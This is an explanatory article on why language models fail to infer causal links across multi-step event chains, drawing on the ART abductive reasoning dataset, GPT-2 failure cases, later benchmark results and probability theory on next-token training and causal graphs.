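# Why language models fail to capture causal relationships across multi-step event chains

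## Events, causal chains and what it would take to capture them

Language models write text one piece at a time, with each piece a likely continuation of what came before. They write fluent stories and explanations, and since about 2019 researchers have tested whether those explanations name the events that lead from a beginning to an end. *Can Language Models perform Abductive Commonsense Reasoning?* (Kim, 2022) gives a small example of the failure. The task is to write what happened between "Sam always wanted to save up and buy a computer" and "Sam was devastated when he came home to an empty box." Kim tried three versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One worked alone, and two had help from COMET, a model that generates everyday inferences about an event. All three wrote that Sam had not saved enough money, which does not explain the empty box.

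### The missing events

The story has roughly this causal chain. Sam wanted a computer, so he saved, and once he had the money, he bought one. The seller sent a box. Either the computer was never in the box, or somebody took it out before Sam got home. He found the box empty, which devastated him.

GPT-2's sentence breaks the story's causal chain at the second step. If Sam doesn't have enough money, he buys nothing, so there is no box for him to come home to. The sentence still sounds right because it fits both the beginning and the end of the story. People who want to save often fail to, and running short of money upsets them. But the sentence leaves out the box, which is the story's one surprise.

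A generous reader could make the sentence fit. Perhaps Sam was short of money, went to a suspiciously cheap seller and got an empty box. That story is coherent, but the reader had to add the purchase, the seller and the fraud. Almost any sentence can fit between two events if the reader supplies the rest, so asking only whether a sentence could belong to the story is too weak a test.

There is more than one good explanation, though. Kim supposes that somebody scammed Sam. The example comes from ART, a dataset of about 20,000 such gaps that Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues built from five-sentence stories for *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019). The dataset's answer is "The computer was delivered on the front porch," which also skips an event, since the reader has to work out that a thief got to the porch first. Sam's two sentences fit both the scam and the theft. Both explanations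 require that Sam saved up and paid, which GPT-2's sentence contradicts.

### Events, links and graphs

An event is something that happens at a particular time and that you can state in a clause, such as "the box arrived". A causal link joins two events when the second would not have happened as it did without the first. If the seller had not sent a box, Sam would not have come home to one, so those two events are linked. Sam's breakfast has no causal link to the box being empty, because the box would still have been empty if Sam had skipped breakfast. The philosopher David Lewis developed the best-known theory of this kind in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains it and the objections to it.

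A causal chain is a series of events in which each causes the next, so that the first affects the last through the ones between. Lewis needed chains because the simple test fails when there is a backup cause. The encyclopedia's example has two assassins, but the same problem could arise with Sam's parcel. Suppose two warehouse workers both plan to steal the computer. One takes it, and the other sees this and goes home. If the first worker had not taken it, the second would have, so the box would have been empty either way. By the simple test, then, the actual thief did not cause the loss. Applying the test to each step gives the right answer. The computer is in the first worker's bag because of the first worker's plan. By then the second worker has left, so if the computer were not in that bag, it would be in Sam's box.

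Causes also seldom work alone. Many parcels sit on porches all day untouched. Sun, Chao and Li (2023), in *Event Causality Is Key to Computational Story Understanding*, therefore allow two definitions of a cause. It is either necessary or sufficient in combination with other factors, or it raises the probability of its effect. In practice they rely on commonsense judgment, because probabilities are hard to determine in a fictional world. They also list four kinds of causal link found in stories, all of which appear in Sam's story. His wish motivates him to save, his saving makes the purchase possible, the thief physically empties the box, and the empty box causes a feeling.

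These are all links between particular events. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) distinguish them from general causal knowledge in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*. Knowing that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, for example, is different from knowing whether it caused a particular patient's cancer. A model may have plenty of general causal knowledge in its weights and still get Sam's case wrong.

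An event in a story can have several causes or several effects. A causal graph is a diagram with events as points and causal links as arrows. Sun and colleagues use the story of Dan, who misses the school bus, calls his friend Pete for a ride, gets the ride and is still late for his first class. Their graph has arrows from the missed bus to the phone call, from the phone call to the late ride, and directly from the missed bus to the late ride. The missed bus is therefore a fork, a cause with several effects, and the late ride is a collider, an effect with several causes.

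In a fork, where one event has two effects, it is easy to mistake one effect for the cause of the other. Sam's purchase lowered his bank balance and also caused a parcel to be sent to him. His balance fell before the parcel arrived, but that did not cause the delivery. Concluding that it did, because it came first, is the post hoc fallacy.

In a collider, where two causes share an effect, evidence for one cause weakens the case for the other. If a neighbor's camera shows a thief on the porch, Sam has less reason to suspect the seller. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people do too little of it. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave more than 20 language models the same questions about two causes of one effect that 48 students had answered in an earlier study. Learning that one cause was present lowered the students' belief in the other by only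 about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the models lowered their estimates by much more. But those questions state the causal links outright, and in Sam's story the model has to find them.

### How many hops

A hop is one step of inference from a fact or event to the next, so the number of hops in a story depends on how it is divided into events. Kim counts four in Sam's story without listing them. They could be the steps from wanting to saving, saving to buying, buying to the scam, and the scam to the empty box. Adding the step from the box to Sam's despair makes five, and splitting the purchase into choosing, ordering and paying makes seven. Describing the purchase and the scam as one event, "a crook sold him an empty box", reduces Kim's four to three. If the thief replaces the scam, delivery and theft are separate events, and there are five hops from the wish to the empty box.

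People divide what they see just as flexibly. Mura, Petersen and colleagues (2013), in *IBES*, showed viewers two short videos of manual work and had them tap a button at each boundary between events, once for coarse events and once for fine ones. Another group cut the same videos into steps for an instruction manual, and their number of steps fell between the coarse and fine counts.

Research on multi-hop questions, which require joining several pieces of information, has the same problem. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the definition of a hop "ambiguous in itself". Some datasets count a move from one document to another, others count a move between paragraphs of the same document, and they differ on whether a step of everyday knowledge counts. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) counts one hop for each document, however much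 information the model takes from it. By that rule Sam's story, which is two sentences in one text, could not have four hops. A finding that accuracy drops after a certain number of hops is therefore hard to interpret without the counting rule, and hop counts from different datasets cannot be compared directly.

### Explaining and predicting

To fill the gap in Sam's story, a model needs abduction, which means inferring the event or fact that would best explain an observation. *Abduction* quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's schema for it: we observe a surprising fact; if A were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. If a thief had emptied the parcel, an empty box would be a matter of course. If Sam had never saved enough, an empty computer box would be more surprising. Both the thief and the scam fit Peirce's schema. Douven (2025) points out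 in *Supplement to Abduction* that Peirce's writings on abduction never mention a best explanation, and that ranking satisfactory explanations against each other is central to the modern notion.

Bhagavatula and colleagues put the ranking into a formula. Call the first observation O1, the later one O2 and the candidate explanation h. Then, by Bayes' rule,

P(h | O1, O2) ∝ P(O2 | h, O1) × P(h | O1)

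The last factor is how likely the explanation is given only the beginning. The factor before it is how likely the ending is given the beginning and the explanation. "Sam didn't save enough" scores high on the last factor and very low on the one before it. Crowd workers reviewed 1,000 of the wrong explanations in ART and judged that 45.3% had the same problem, being plausible after the first event but unlikely to lead to the second.

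An explanation must also fit the beginning and end of a chain together. In another of the paper's examples, Carl goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves frustrated. A rude cashier could explain an ordinary shopper's frustration. A reader has to consider Carl's errand and his mood together to prefer the explanation that the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones.

Predicting what comes next is a different task from capturing causes. In next-token training, a program cuts a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds the model a stretch of them. The model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The procedure never checks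 whether the model worked out why one event followed another, so a good prediction counts the same however the model reached it.

This left-to-right habit can't fully explain Sam's case, because Kim's three versions of GPT-2 received both sentences before generating any text and had extra training on this very task. The later event seems to carry less weight. In *Back to the Future*, Qin, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) had people rate explanations from a GPT-2 with the same extra training, on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanations scored 0.510 for fit with the first event and 0.375 for fit with the later one. Human-written explanations scored 0.879 and 0.823, so they also fitted the first event better, but the gap was less than half as large.

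Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. It makes better use of the same left-to-right mechanism, because each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. Once a model has written that there is a box, so Sam must have bought something, so he must have had the money, "he didn't save enough" is no longer a likely continuation. Without those steps, the model has to connect the facts inside the network, through unwritten reasoning. Dettki and colleagues padded their questions with irrelevant text and found that step-by-step answers kept many models' causal judgments steadier. *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of chemistry questions, found that reasoning models wrote more as the number of hops rose. When the models were given the relevant text, their accuracy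 on multi-hop questions stayed about level, slightly below their accuracy on single-hop questions. On the single-hop questions, accuracy fell as the output got longer.

### Four tests

A model that captures a causal chain should be able to supply missing events, give the same answer when the story is told in another order, give a different answer when a link changes, and answer correctly about events that are far apart. Researchers have built experiments to test each of these abilities.

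Sam's story tests the ability to infer missing events. Bhagavatula and colleagues asked crowd workers "What happened in-between?" Such questions are easier to ask than to mark. A marker whose only reference answer was the porch delivery would reject Kim's scam, though it explains the box just as well. Someone therefore has to judge each answer on its merits, or the test has to offer a fixed choice of explanations.

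To test the effect of order, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, had a model write stories from a known causal chain, sometimes with the links in reverse. In one reversed story, a charity fundraiser succeeds because of a wine tasting, which came about because of an art exhibition. The wording makes clear what caused what. A model that takes whatever the story mentions first as the cause will be right about every story told forwards but wrong about this one. A cue like this, which often gives the right answer without the model working out the causal link, is called a shortcut.

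Models can also use stored knowledge as a shortcut. Changing the order in which a story is told will not expose this, because what a model learned in training stays the same, but changing a causal link will. Yamin and colleagues wrote stories in which a stressful job leads to lack of sleep and the lack of sleep leads to happiness, then asked whether the job led to the happiness. The correct answer is yes, because it did in the story, even if that is not what usually happens. An older version of the test has the model revise a story. For *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) had some crowd workers change the second sentence of a story and others rewrite the ending to match. A good rewrite changes what depended on the old sentence and leaves everything else alone, which is harder than it sounds. If Sam has the parcel sent to his office, for example,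 the new version should drop the thief on the porch but keep the dishonest seller and Sam's depleted savings.

The test of distance uses questions about events with many others between them, such as whether Sam's wish for a computer led to his despair. Zhao and colleagues report that recent models do very well on yes-or-no causal questions about a few sentences, but much worse when the text is long and an event has several causes of different strength. Good scores on stories as short as Sam's are therefore weak evidence that a model can identify causes in a long police report.

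On Lewis's theory, if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third, but some philosophers deny this. Suppose the theft makes Sam complain, the complaint makes the seller send a replacement, and the replacement gives Sam his computer. Each event causes the next, but Sam would have had a computer without the theft, so it sounds odd to say that the thief got him one. Yamin and colleagues follow Lewis. When their experiments ask whether one event caused a distant one, the correct answer is yes whenever a chain of stated causal links connects the two.

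## Explanations that models write, and how people judged them

One bad answer to Sam's story, a single gap in ART, doesn't show how often models get causes wrong. Measuring that takes a large set of gaps, models to fill them and people to judge the results. Bhagavatula and colleagues had all three in 2019, and Kim and several research teams in 2026 have since used their dataset.

### How ART was made

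Bhagavatula and colleagues took the first and last sentences of stories from the ROCStories collection. They paid crowd workers about seven cents each time to write one sentence explaining how the first led to the last. The sentence had to be shorter than ten words, simple enough for a child and free of extra information. A chain like Sam's cannot fit within those limits, so even a good explanation leaves steps for the reader to infer, as the one about the porch delivery does.

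Other workers then received complete three-sentence stories and changed a few words of the middle sentence, the explanation, so that each story stopped making sense. Of the roughly 239,000 explanations in ART's training set, about 167,000 are deliberately bad.

ART has two tasks. In the first, a model chooses between a good explanation and a bad one. Arthur (2026) gives a typical question in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the story ends with "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The two explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or that his phone started ringing during a performance. Both could happen at a fair, but performers would only need to cover up the phone. In the second task, the model sees only the beginning and end of the story and writes the explanation itself.

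People who write wrong answers on purpose tend to leave patterns, such as favorite words, and a model can learn to spot these without following the story. To remove such shortcuts, the team used adversarial filtering. They trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on a random part of the data and used it to score the explanations for the rest. Where BERT could tell the good explanation from the bad one, a program looked for another pair for the same story that was harder for BERT to separate. After 50 rounds, BERT's accuracy had fallen from over 88% to 68.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing. People got 91.4%, based on the majority vote of several workers on each question.

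The filtering accounts for some of the gap between BERT and people. When the team filtered with GPT, the model before GPT-2, GPT dropped to 52.6% while BERT reached 72.0%. Some cues also survived the filtering, since BERT still got 59.5% when it saw only the two explanations and not the story. Some questions also have no clearly wrong option. When crowd workers reviewed 1,000 wrong explanations, they found that 22.2% also made a coherent story, though a less likely one.

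### How people marked GPT-2

For the writing task, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on ART's good explanations, then had it fill gaps it had not seen in training. Crowd workers read the beginning, the end and one explanation, and judged whether the explanation accounted for what happened. They accepted 42.3% of GPT-2's explanations and 96.0% of those written by people.

The team also tried giving GPT-2 everyday knowledge from COMET, a model trained on ATOMIC's if-then statements about ordinary events. For any event, COMET writes nine kinds of inference, such as why the person acted, what they had to do first, how they feel afterwards and what other people will want. The share of acceptable explanations fell to 38.3% when GPT-2 received these inferences as extra text, but rose to 44.6% when it received them as embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a network.

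COMET probably helped so little because it works on one event at a time. From the first sentence of Sam's story it might infer that he needs to earn money, and from the last that he feels sad. GPT-2 got both of these right but missed the purchase, which a reader can infer only from the two sentences together.

These ratings measure how often the explanations failed, but not why. Workers only accepted or rejected a sentence, so one that contradicted the story counted the same as one that skipped a vital step.

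### Kim's failure cases

Kim examined the errors in individual sentences for the final project of a big data course at Yonsei University in South Korea. Kim ran the trained models with the ART team's published code and presented six stories that, in Kim's view, GPT-2 had failed to explain with or without COMET. Kim blamed missed causal relationships, as in Sam's story, along with a weak grasp of negation and a tendency to stray from the situation.

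In the example for negation, Nikki wants candy at the beginning and is very mad at her mother at the end. In ART's answer, her mother wouldn't buy candy because it is bad for Nikki's teeth. GPT-2 wrote that Nikki got candy from her mom. (Kim writes that all three versions had her getting candy from her mother, but the two with COMET had her leaving a deli and going to the store.) Kim's explanation is that the model failed to infer that Nikki did not get what she wanted. But GPT-2's sentence fails in the same way as the one about Sam's savings. It follows naturally from the beginning, because people who want candy often get some, but it takes away her reason to be mad.

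In another story, a cat suns itself by a window and then sleeps there for two hours. GPT-2 wrote that the cat was sleeping in a shady spot, which contradicts both sentences of the story. Kim explained Sam's case by saying that four hops are very hard for a model to learn. That can't explain the error about the cat, since hardly anything happens between the beginning and end of its story.

Some of the sentences Kim lists are not clearly failures. In one story, the narrator loves video games but can't play until buying "a new one". ART's answer is that a flood broke the PlayStation. GPT-2 with COMET embeddings wrote "I had a cracked computer", which explains the ending about as well. In another story, Amy and her roommate Sue don't speak for weeks. Kim wanted a cause inside their room, like ART's answer that Sue was messy. One version wrote that Amy asked Sue to come to work on time and Sue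 arrived late. Kim grants that the two might also be coworkers, in which case the lateness could explain the silence.

Kim's examples show that the failure exists and that COMET did not fix it in these cases. How common the failure is remains unknown, because Kim picked the examples, judged them alone and gave no count. Kim also did not test whether the number of hops caused the failure, which would require stories that differ in the number of hops and in little else.

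### Why shared words are a poor measure

Kim scored the three versions of GPT-2 on ART only with automatic measures, which compare a model's sentence with a reference sentence. The best known, BLEU-4, calculates what share of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. It then combines the four shares and lowers the score if the output is too short. A perfect match scores 100.

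In Sam's case, the reference is "The computer was delivered on the front porch." The explanation "Somebody scammed Sam" accounts for the empty box but shares no words with the reference. GPT-2's failed sentence, "Sam didn't save enough money for the computer", shares two, "the computer". A sentence like "The computer was safe on the front porch" would score best because it changes only one word of the reference, but it doesn't explain the empty box.

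Comparing explanations with reference texts is a poor way to judge them. Crowd workers accepted 96.0% of the human-written explanations, yet these scored only 8.25 on BLEU-4, because two people who explain the same gap seldom choose the same words. GPT-2 scored 2.23 alone and 2.29 when given COMET's inferences as text, although the workers accepted fewer of the explanations it wrote with that help. In Kim's re-run, the three versions scored between 3.06 and 4.13. The re-run's scores were higher than the 2019 scores in 11 of 15 comparisons across five measures of this kind. This suggests that the re-run worked, but it is not evidence of better explanations.

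The score had barely moved seven years after GPT-2. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction with its own set of tests, reports a BLEU-4 of 3.84 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The survey used 300 ART stories rather than the full test set, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But BLEU-4 is also misleading within the survey, where every model filled the same gaps. Qwen2.5 3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 3.03, higher than the 2.18 of Qwen3 32B, which is ten times larger. A judge that read the explanations accepted 64.6% of the small model's and 85.0% of the large one's.

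### New models and new judges

Salimi and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to judge the explanations, a task that crowd workers had done in 2019. They instructed it to label each explanation valid or invalid based on whether the explanation fitted both sentences, connected them in a plausible and meaningful way, and was clear and brief. Gemini labeled 94.0% of GPT-5.4's explanations valid.

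The improvement on GPT-2's 42.3% is surely real, since Gemini did not accept everything and rejected more than a third of what the smallest model wrote. Its exact size is unknown because Gemini did not judge the validity of GPT-2's sentences or the human ones in the study, and a language model may be more lenient or stricter than a crowd worker.

Gemini also compared each explanation with the human one from ART, and preferred GPT-5.4's 71.3% of the time. It could also declare a tie, so the human sentence won at most 28.7% of the comparisons. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the human sentences were easy to beat. Crowd workers wrote them in under ten words for seven cents each, and those in ART's test questions were selected by a search for good explanations that BERT confused with bad ones. The one about the porch delivery, for example, would lose to almost any sentence that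 mentioned a thief. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, also won 71.3% of the time.

A language model may also rate another model's writing higher because of its style. Salimi and colleagues told Gemini not to reward polish or an AI-like style for a different dataset, but their instructions for ART contain no such warning.

That other dataset is UNcommonsense, in which the ending is unlikely given the beginning, as with Sam's empty box. In one story the narrator dances terribly at a club and breaks a friend's toe, but the friends decide to keep inviting the narrator because it is so much fun. A good explanation is that they found the dancing hilarious. On 200 such stories, Gemini preferred GPT-5.4's explanation to the crowd worker's 84.0% of the time, against 56.0% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Against crowd workers' explanations that a language model had improved, GPT-5.4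 won 61.5% of the time and GPT-4o 33.0%. On ART the two models were less than four points apart, so the newer model seems to have gained most on surprising endings.

Models score much lower under a stricter marking rule. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *AbductionBench*, most of them newer than GPT-5.4 and half of them small. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, accepted an explanation only if it named the same cause as the reference. On ART, the models averaged 38.2% when writing explanations and 84.5% when choosing them. The paper concludes that proposing an explanation is harder than recognizing one.

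These numbers are poor evidence for that claim, though it may well be true. Under this rule even Kim's scam would score zero, so the task is partly to guess which good explanation a particular crowd worker thought of. The same rule gave an average of 60.7% on UNcommonsense, perhaps because a strange ending leaves fewer possible causes. The team read samples of the judge's decisions and adjusted its instructions, but did not measure how often people agreed with the judge.

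### Choosing between two explanations

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problems with judges because each has an official answer. In the April survey, GPT-5.4 got 87.2% of 500 ART questions right, the same as GPT-4o and below the 91.4% for people. The models were instructed to reply with only "1" or "2", so they could not write out their reasoning in the answer. The survey gives no setting for hidden reasoning, which some models do before they reply, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4 used it.

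Newer models have closed the gap with humans. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Luna scored 88.0% when answering directly and 93.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94.0% answering directly and 93.3% with written reasoning. Written reasoning helped a weaker model more, raising Qwen-3.5-4B from 71.3% to 87.3%. But the test used only 50 ART questions, so each question is worth two points, and the difference between 94.0% and the human score of 91.4% is about one question.

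The human score of 91.4% also needs care because it comes from a vote. Arthur gave 160 of ART's test questions to 120 people, 40 questions each, and the average person got 78.8% right. Three such people voting independently would reach the right answer about 88% of the time, so voting alone could explain much of the gap. Arthur also asked people to answer as quickly as they could while staying accurate, which may have lowered their scores. Eight language models scored between 82.5% and 89.4% on the same questions, so a typical model from 2025 did better than a typical person answering quickly, and about as well as a small group voting.

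People and models also struggled with the same questions. People were right 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing, on questions that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, and 84.6% of the time on questions that at least three quarters got right. Arthur takes the shared mistakes as a sign that the models were working through the problems and had not memorized the answers, though he can't rule out that ART was in their training data. Another explanation is that the questions are flawed. If both options make a coherent story in a fifth of ART's questions, people and models would both have to guess on the closest ones. The last few points of accuracy on ART may then measure agreement with a crowd worker more than understanding of causes.

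Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, at low and high reasoning effort. Higher effort raised its accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the one-third of questions that people found hardest, but made no reliable difference on the easiest third.

### Longer mysteries

ART's stories are two sentences long, and the missing event is usually a single step. The April survey also included two sets of mysteries in which the clues are scattered through a much longer text. True Detective has 191 puzzles, each with a list of possible solutions. MuSR has 250 murder stories, each with two suspects, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

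| | ART, choosing | True Detective | MuSR murders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.8 | 21.9 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.2 | 31.4 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2 | 42.9 | 60.8 |
| People | 91.4 | 47.0 | 92.1 |

The average person solves fewer than half of the True Detective puzzles, while the best solvers manage over 80%. GPT-5.4 scored close to the average person and far below the best solvers. MuSR is easy for people, but GPT-5.4 did little better than guessing on it.

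In one MuSR story, a blowgun dart kills a dancer in his studio. Homer, one suspect, owns several blowguns, trained with them in the special forces and had quarreled with the dancer about money. Clara, the other, is an expert at darts and has a blowgun on her wall, and the dancer had stolen her necklace and cheated her through a fake charity. Somebody saw Clara near the studio just before the death, but nothing in the story places Homer there. To name Clara, a reader must collect remarks from all over the text, sort them into means, motive and opportunity, and notice that the story gives Homer no opportunity. Here too, the instructions allowed GPT-5.4 to give only the number of its answer. Unless it used hidden reasoning, it had to do all of this without writing out any steps.

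Scores on such mysteries can improve. The best model in *AbductionBench* scored 73.3% on 50 True Detective puzzles, well above the average person. That study has no MuSR scores, but in *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) found that extra training on different tasks improved a small model's score more on the MuSR murders than on any other test.

Written reasoning seems to matter more when the text is long. On inputs of more than 2,000 tokens from several datasets, GPT-5.6-Luna got 27.5% right when it answered directly, 85.8% when it wrote three or four steps first, and 33.3% when it wrote eight. Salimi and colleagues warn that longer reasoning may be a sign of harder cases, so these figures don't show that the extra steps caused the errors. Likewise, the cases with three or four steps may have been easy ones, which would make written reasoning look more helpful than it is.

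A model can write out the right events and still give the wrong answer. In one True Detective puzzle, a man dies in the fitting room of a department store. Ed has left the fitting room by 10:25, and a salesman sees the victim alive at 10:36. Justin goes in with a sweater at 10:45 and leaves the department at 11:04 without buying it. The salesman finds the body at 11:10. In its reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna went over most of these times and called Justin a likely suspect, but it answered Ed, who had left before the victim was last seen alive. The instructions included a warning that the obvious reading of these puzzles is usually wrong, which may have pushed the model away from Justin, the correct answer.

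Conversely, Gemini-3.8-Flash correctly named Clara, but the last step of its reasoning was about whether Homer had the opportunity and never mentioned her. Grading only the final answers would mark the first model wrong and Gemini-3.8-Flash right, although both had found the culprit along the way and neither had reasoned to a conclusion.

Models also tend to keep their first explanation when evidence arrives in stages. *AbductionBench* includes 50 cases in which a model must identify the group behind a cyberattack. The model receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and names a suspect after each turn. In 78.5% of 400 runs, it named the same group every time. It moved from a wrong first guess to a right final answer in only seven runs. The team switched off hidden reasoning or set it to the minimum for these runs, so the models had little chance to reconsider between turns.

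## What theory says about next-word training and causal links

GPT-2, which attributed Sam's empty box to his savings, and GPT-5.6-Luna, which attributed a murder to a man who had left the fitting room before it happened, both learned mostly by predicting the next piece of text. Mathematical results support a weaker version of the claim that this training teaches a model which words go together but nothing about what causes what. They also point to two other sources of failure. Small errors multiply along a chain of events, and a network has a limited number of layers in which to follow the chain.

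### What the training rewards

Next-token training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss. For a model with weights θ, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability the model assigned to it given the earlier tokens. The sum runs over every position in every training text. Suppose one text reads "Sam came home to an empty box. Somebody had stolen the computer." If the model gave "stolen" a probability of 25%, that word adds 1.39 to the loss. At 50%, it adds 0.69. The loss is the same whether the model favored the word because it often follows "somebody had" or because it inferred that the computer must once have been in the box.

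Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) point out in *CausalFlip* that this objective rewards any regularity that improves prediction, including misleading ones, so a model can lower its loss a lot without learning causes. Learning causes can also lower the loss, because sometimes the cause is the best guide to the next word. If the blowgun mystery ended with the killer's name, a model that went by word counts might predict "Homer", because he owns more blowguns. A model that took into account his lack of opportunity would predict "Clara" and get a lower loss. But that is one word in a long story, and grammar, topic and habit are enough to predict most of the others, so the objective gives models only a weak incentive to learn causes.

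Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, go further and argue that language models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes. They compare two ways of splitting up a probability. A language model splits the probability of a text word by word:

P(x) = P(x_1) × P(x_2 | x_1) × … × P(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1})

A causal graph splits the probability of a set of events by their direct causes:

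P(X_1, …, X_n) = Π P(X_i | direct causes of X_i)

In their example, rain makes the ground wet, and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know that the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us further predict how people walk, so the causal formula leaves out the rain. The word-by-word formula keeps every earlier word, including "rained".

This shows less than Wu and colleagues conclude. The word-by-word formula holds for every probability distribution, including those that causal graphs produce. If rain makes no difference once the ground is wet, the best prediction of careful walking is the same with or without the rain. A model that predicts well will therefore learn to ignore the rain at that point. However, the formula does not distinguish causes from other useful clues.

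### Reading the beginning and the end together

The rule that Bhagavatula and colleagues use to rank explanations follows from the definition of conditional probability. For a beginning O1, an ending O2 and an explanation h,

P(h | O1, O2) = P(O2 | h, O1) × P(h | O1) / P(O2 | O1)

Bhagavatula and colleagues leave the denominator out of their formula because it is the same for every explanation. Dropping O1 from the first factor simplifies the formula further, to P(O2 | h) × P(h | O1). They call this the linear chain because it assumes that the beginning affects the ending only through the explanation.

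The assumption fails for Carl, who went to the store desperate for flour tortillas and left very frustrated. The numbers in this table are invented, but they illustrate how the two versions differ.

| | The cashier was rude | The store had no flour tortillas |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this, given Carl's errand: P(h \| O1) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Chance that any shopper then leaves frustrated: P(O2 \| h) | 0.30 | 0.01 |
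| Chance that Carl then leaves frustrated: P(O2 \| h, O1) | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Linear chain | 0.0150 | 0.0004 |
| Full version | 0.0150 | 0.0360 |

Most shoppers don't want flour tortillas and wouldn't notice that the store had run out, so the linear chain favors the rude cashier by a factor of almost 40. The full version takes into account that this shopper came for tortillas, and it favors the missing tortillas by more than two to one. In a causal graph, Carl's errand and the empty shelf both cause his frustration, which makes it a collider, a structure that a linear chain cannot represent.

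However, the linear chain would not have made GPT-2's mistake about Sam, because a lack of savings does not make an empty computer box more likely, whether or not the reader knows about his wish.

Bhagavatula and colleagues used BERT to test both versions on ART, where a model must choose between two explanations. For the linear chain, one network scored the beginning with the explanation, another scored the explanation with the ending, and the program added the scores. For the full version, a single network read all three sentences. On the questions filtered with GPT, the linear chain got 65.3% right and the full version 72.0%. On the questions filtered with BERT, which became the final dataset, the linear chain got 68.9% and the full version 68.6%.

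The team thinks the gap vanished because the full BERT did the filtering, and filtering hurts the model that does it most. The GPT filter gives a fairer comparison, and with it, reading the story as a whole raised accuracy by almost seven points. But a BERT that saw only the ending and the explanations got 68.1% on the same questions, better than the linear chain, so stories like Carl's were a minority, at least for BERT.

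### Why counting leaves causes open

Knowing that two events often occur together doesn't show whether one caused the other. Weber, Rudinger and Van Durme (2020), in *Causal Inference of Script Knowledge*, studied this problem in scripts, the typical sequences of everyday events, such as eating at a restaurant and then paying. Earlier researchers had extracted scripts from text by measuring how strongly one event predicts another. Weber and colleagues object that eating popcorn may predict crying because people do both at sad movies. Likewise, reports of donations and evacuations appear together because hurricanes lead to both.

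An invented example shows how strong such a link can be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 stories include a sad movie. Of those 200, 80% mention popcorn and 50% mention crying. Of the other 800, 5% mention popcorn and 5% mention crying. Within each group, popcorn and crying are independent. Across all 1,000 stories, however, crying appears in 41% of those with popcorn and only 7% of those without.

To find out whether popcorn causes tears, we need to ask what would happen if somebody put popcorn into a story regardless of what else was in it. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework Weber and colleagues use, writes this as do(popcorn). If b stands for the background, here a sad movie or no sad movie, then

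P(crying | do(popcorn)) = Σ P(crying | popcorn, b) × P(b)

The sum is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 14%. Crying is equally common across all 1,000 stories, so adding popcorn doesn't change its probability.

This calculation works only if we already know that the movie leads to the popcorn. Suppose instead that buying popcorn puts people in the mood for a movie, and the movie makes them cry. The graph is then a chain from popcorn to movie to tears, and the probability of all three events is P(popcorn) × P(movie | popcorn) × P(crying | movie). In the fork, where the movie causes both the popcorn and the tears, it is P(movie) × P(popcorn | movie) × P(crying | movie). The two products are always equal, because the first two factors in each multiply to P(popcorn, movie). The counts from the 1,000 stories therefore fit both graphs equally well. But if somebody handed out popcorn, the chain predicts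 tears in 41% of stories, and the fork predicts 14%.

Counts can rule out some graphs. In a collider, the two causes may be unrelated overall but become related when we look only at cases where the effect happened. Neither a chain nor a fork produces that pattern. Knowing the order of events also helps, but not in the popcorn example, because the popcorn comes before the tears in both graphs.

Weber and colleagues got around the problem by drawing a causal graph themselves, based on theories of how people read. They took event sequences from 7,101 novels, and crowd workers read 2,000 passages and marked events that had probably happened but that the text left out. The task was to name an event that came before a given one. For "X fell", their method chose "X tripped", a language model trained on the same kind of sequences chose "X came", and a co-occurrence measure chose "X featured". Crowd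 workers rated how likely the later event was to follow or result from the earlier one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The causal method averaged 49.7, the language model 36.0 and the co-occurrence measure 34.9.

When each method had to add a fourth event to a chain of three, the causal method scored 60.1 and the language model 57.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The causal method handled only pairs and had to average its scores over the chain, which may be why its lead shrank. The language model was tiny by today's standards and relied heavily on common events, with "X came" making up 30% of its answers for pairs. The study is good evidence that correlation is a poor measure of what belongs in a script, but it offers little evidence about what a 2026 model has learned.

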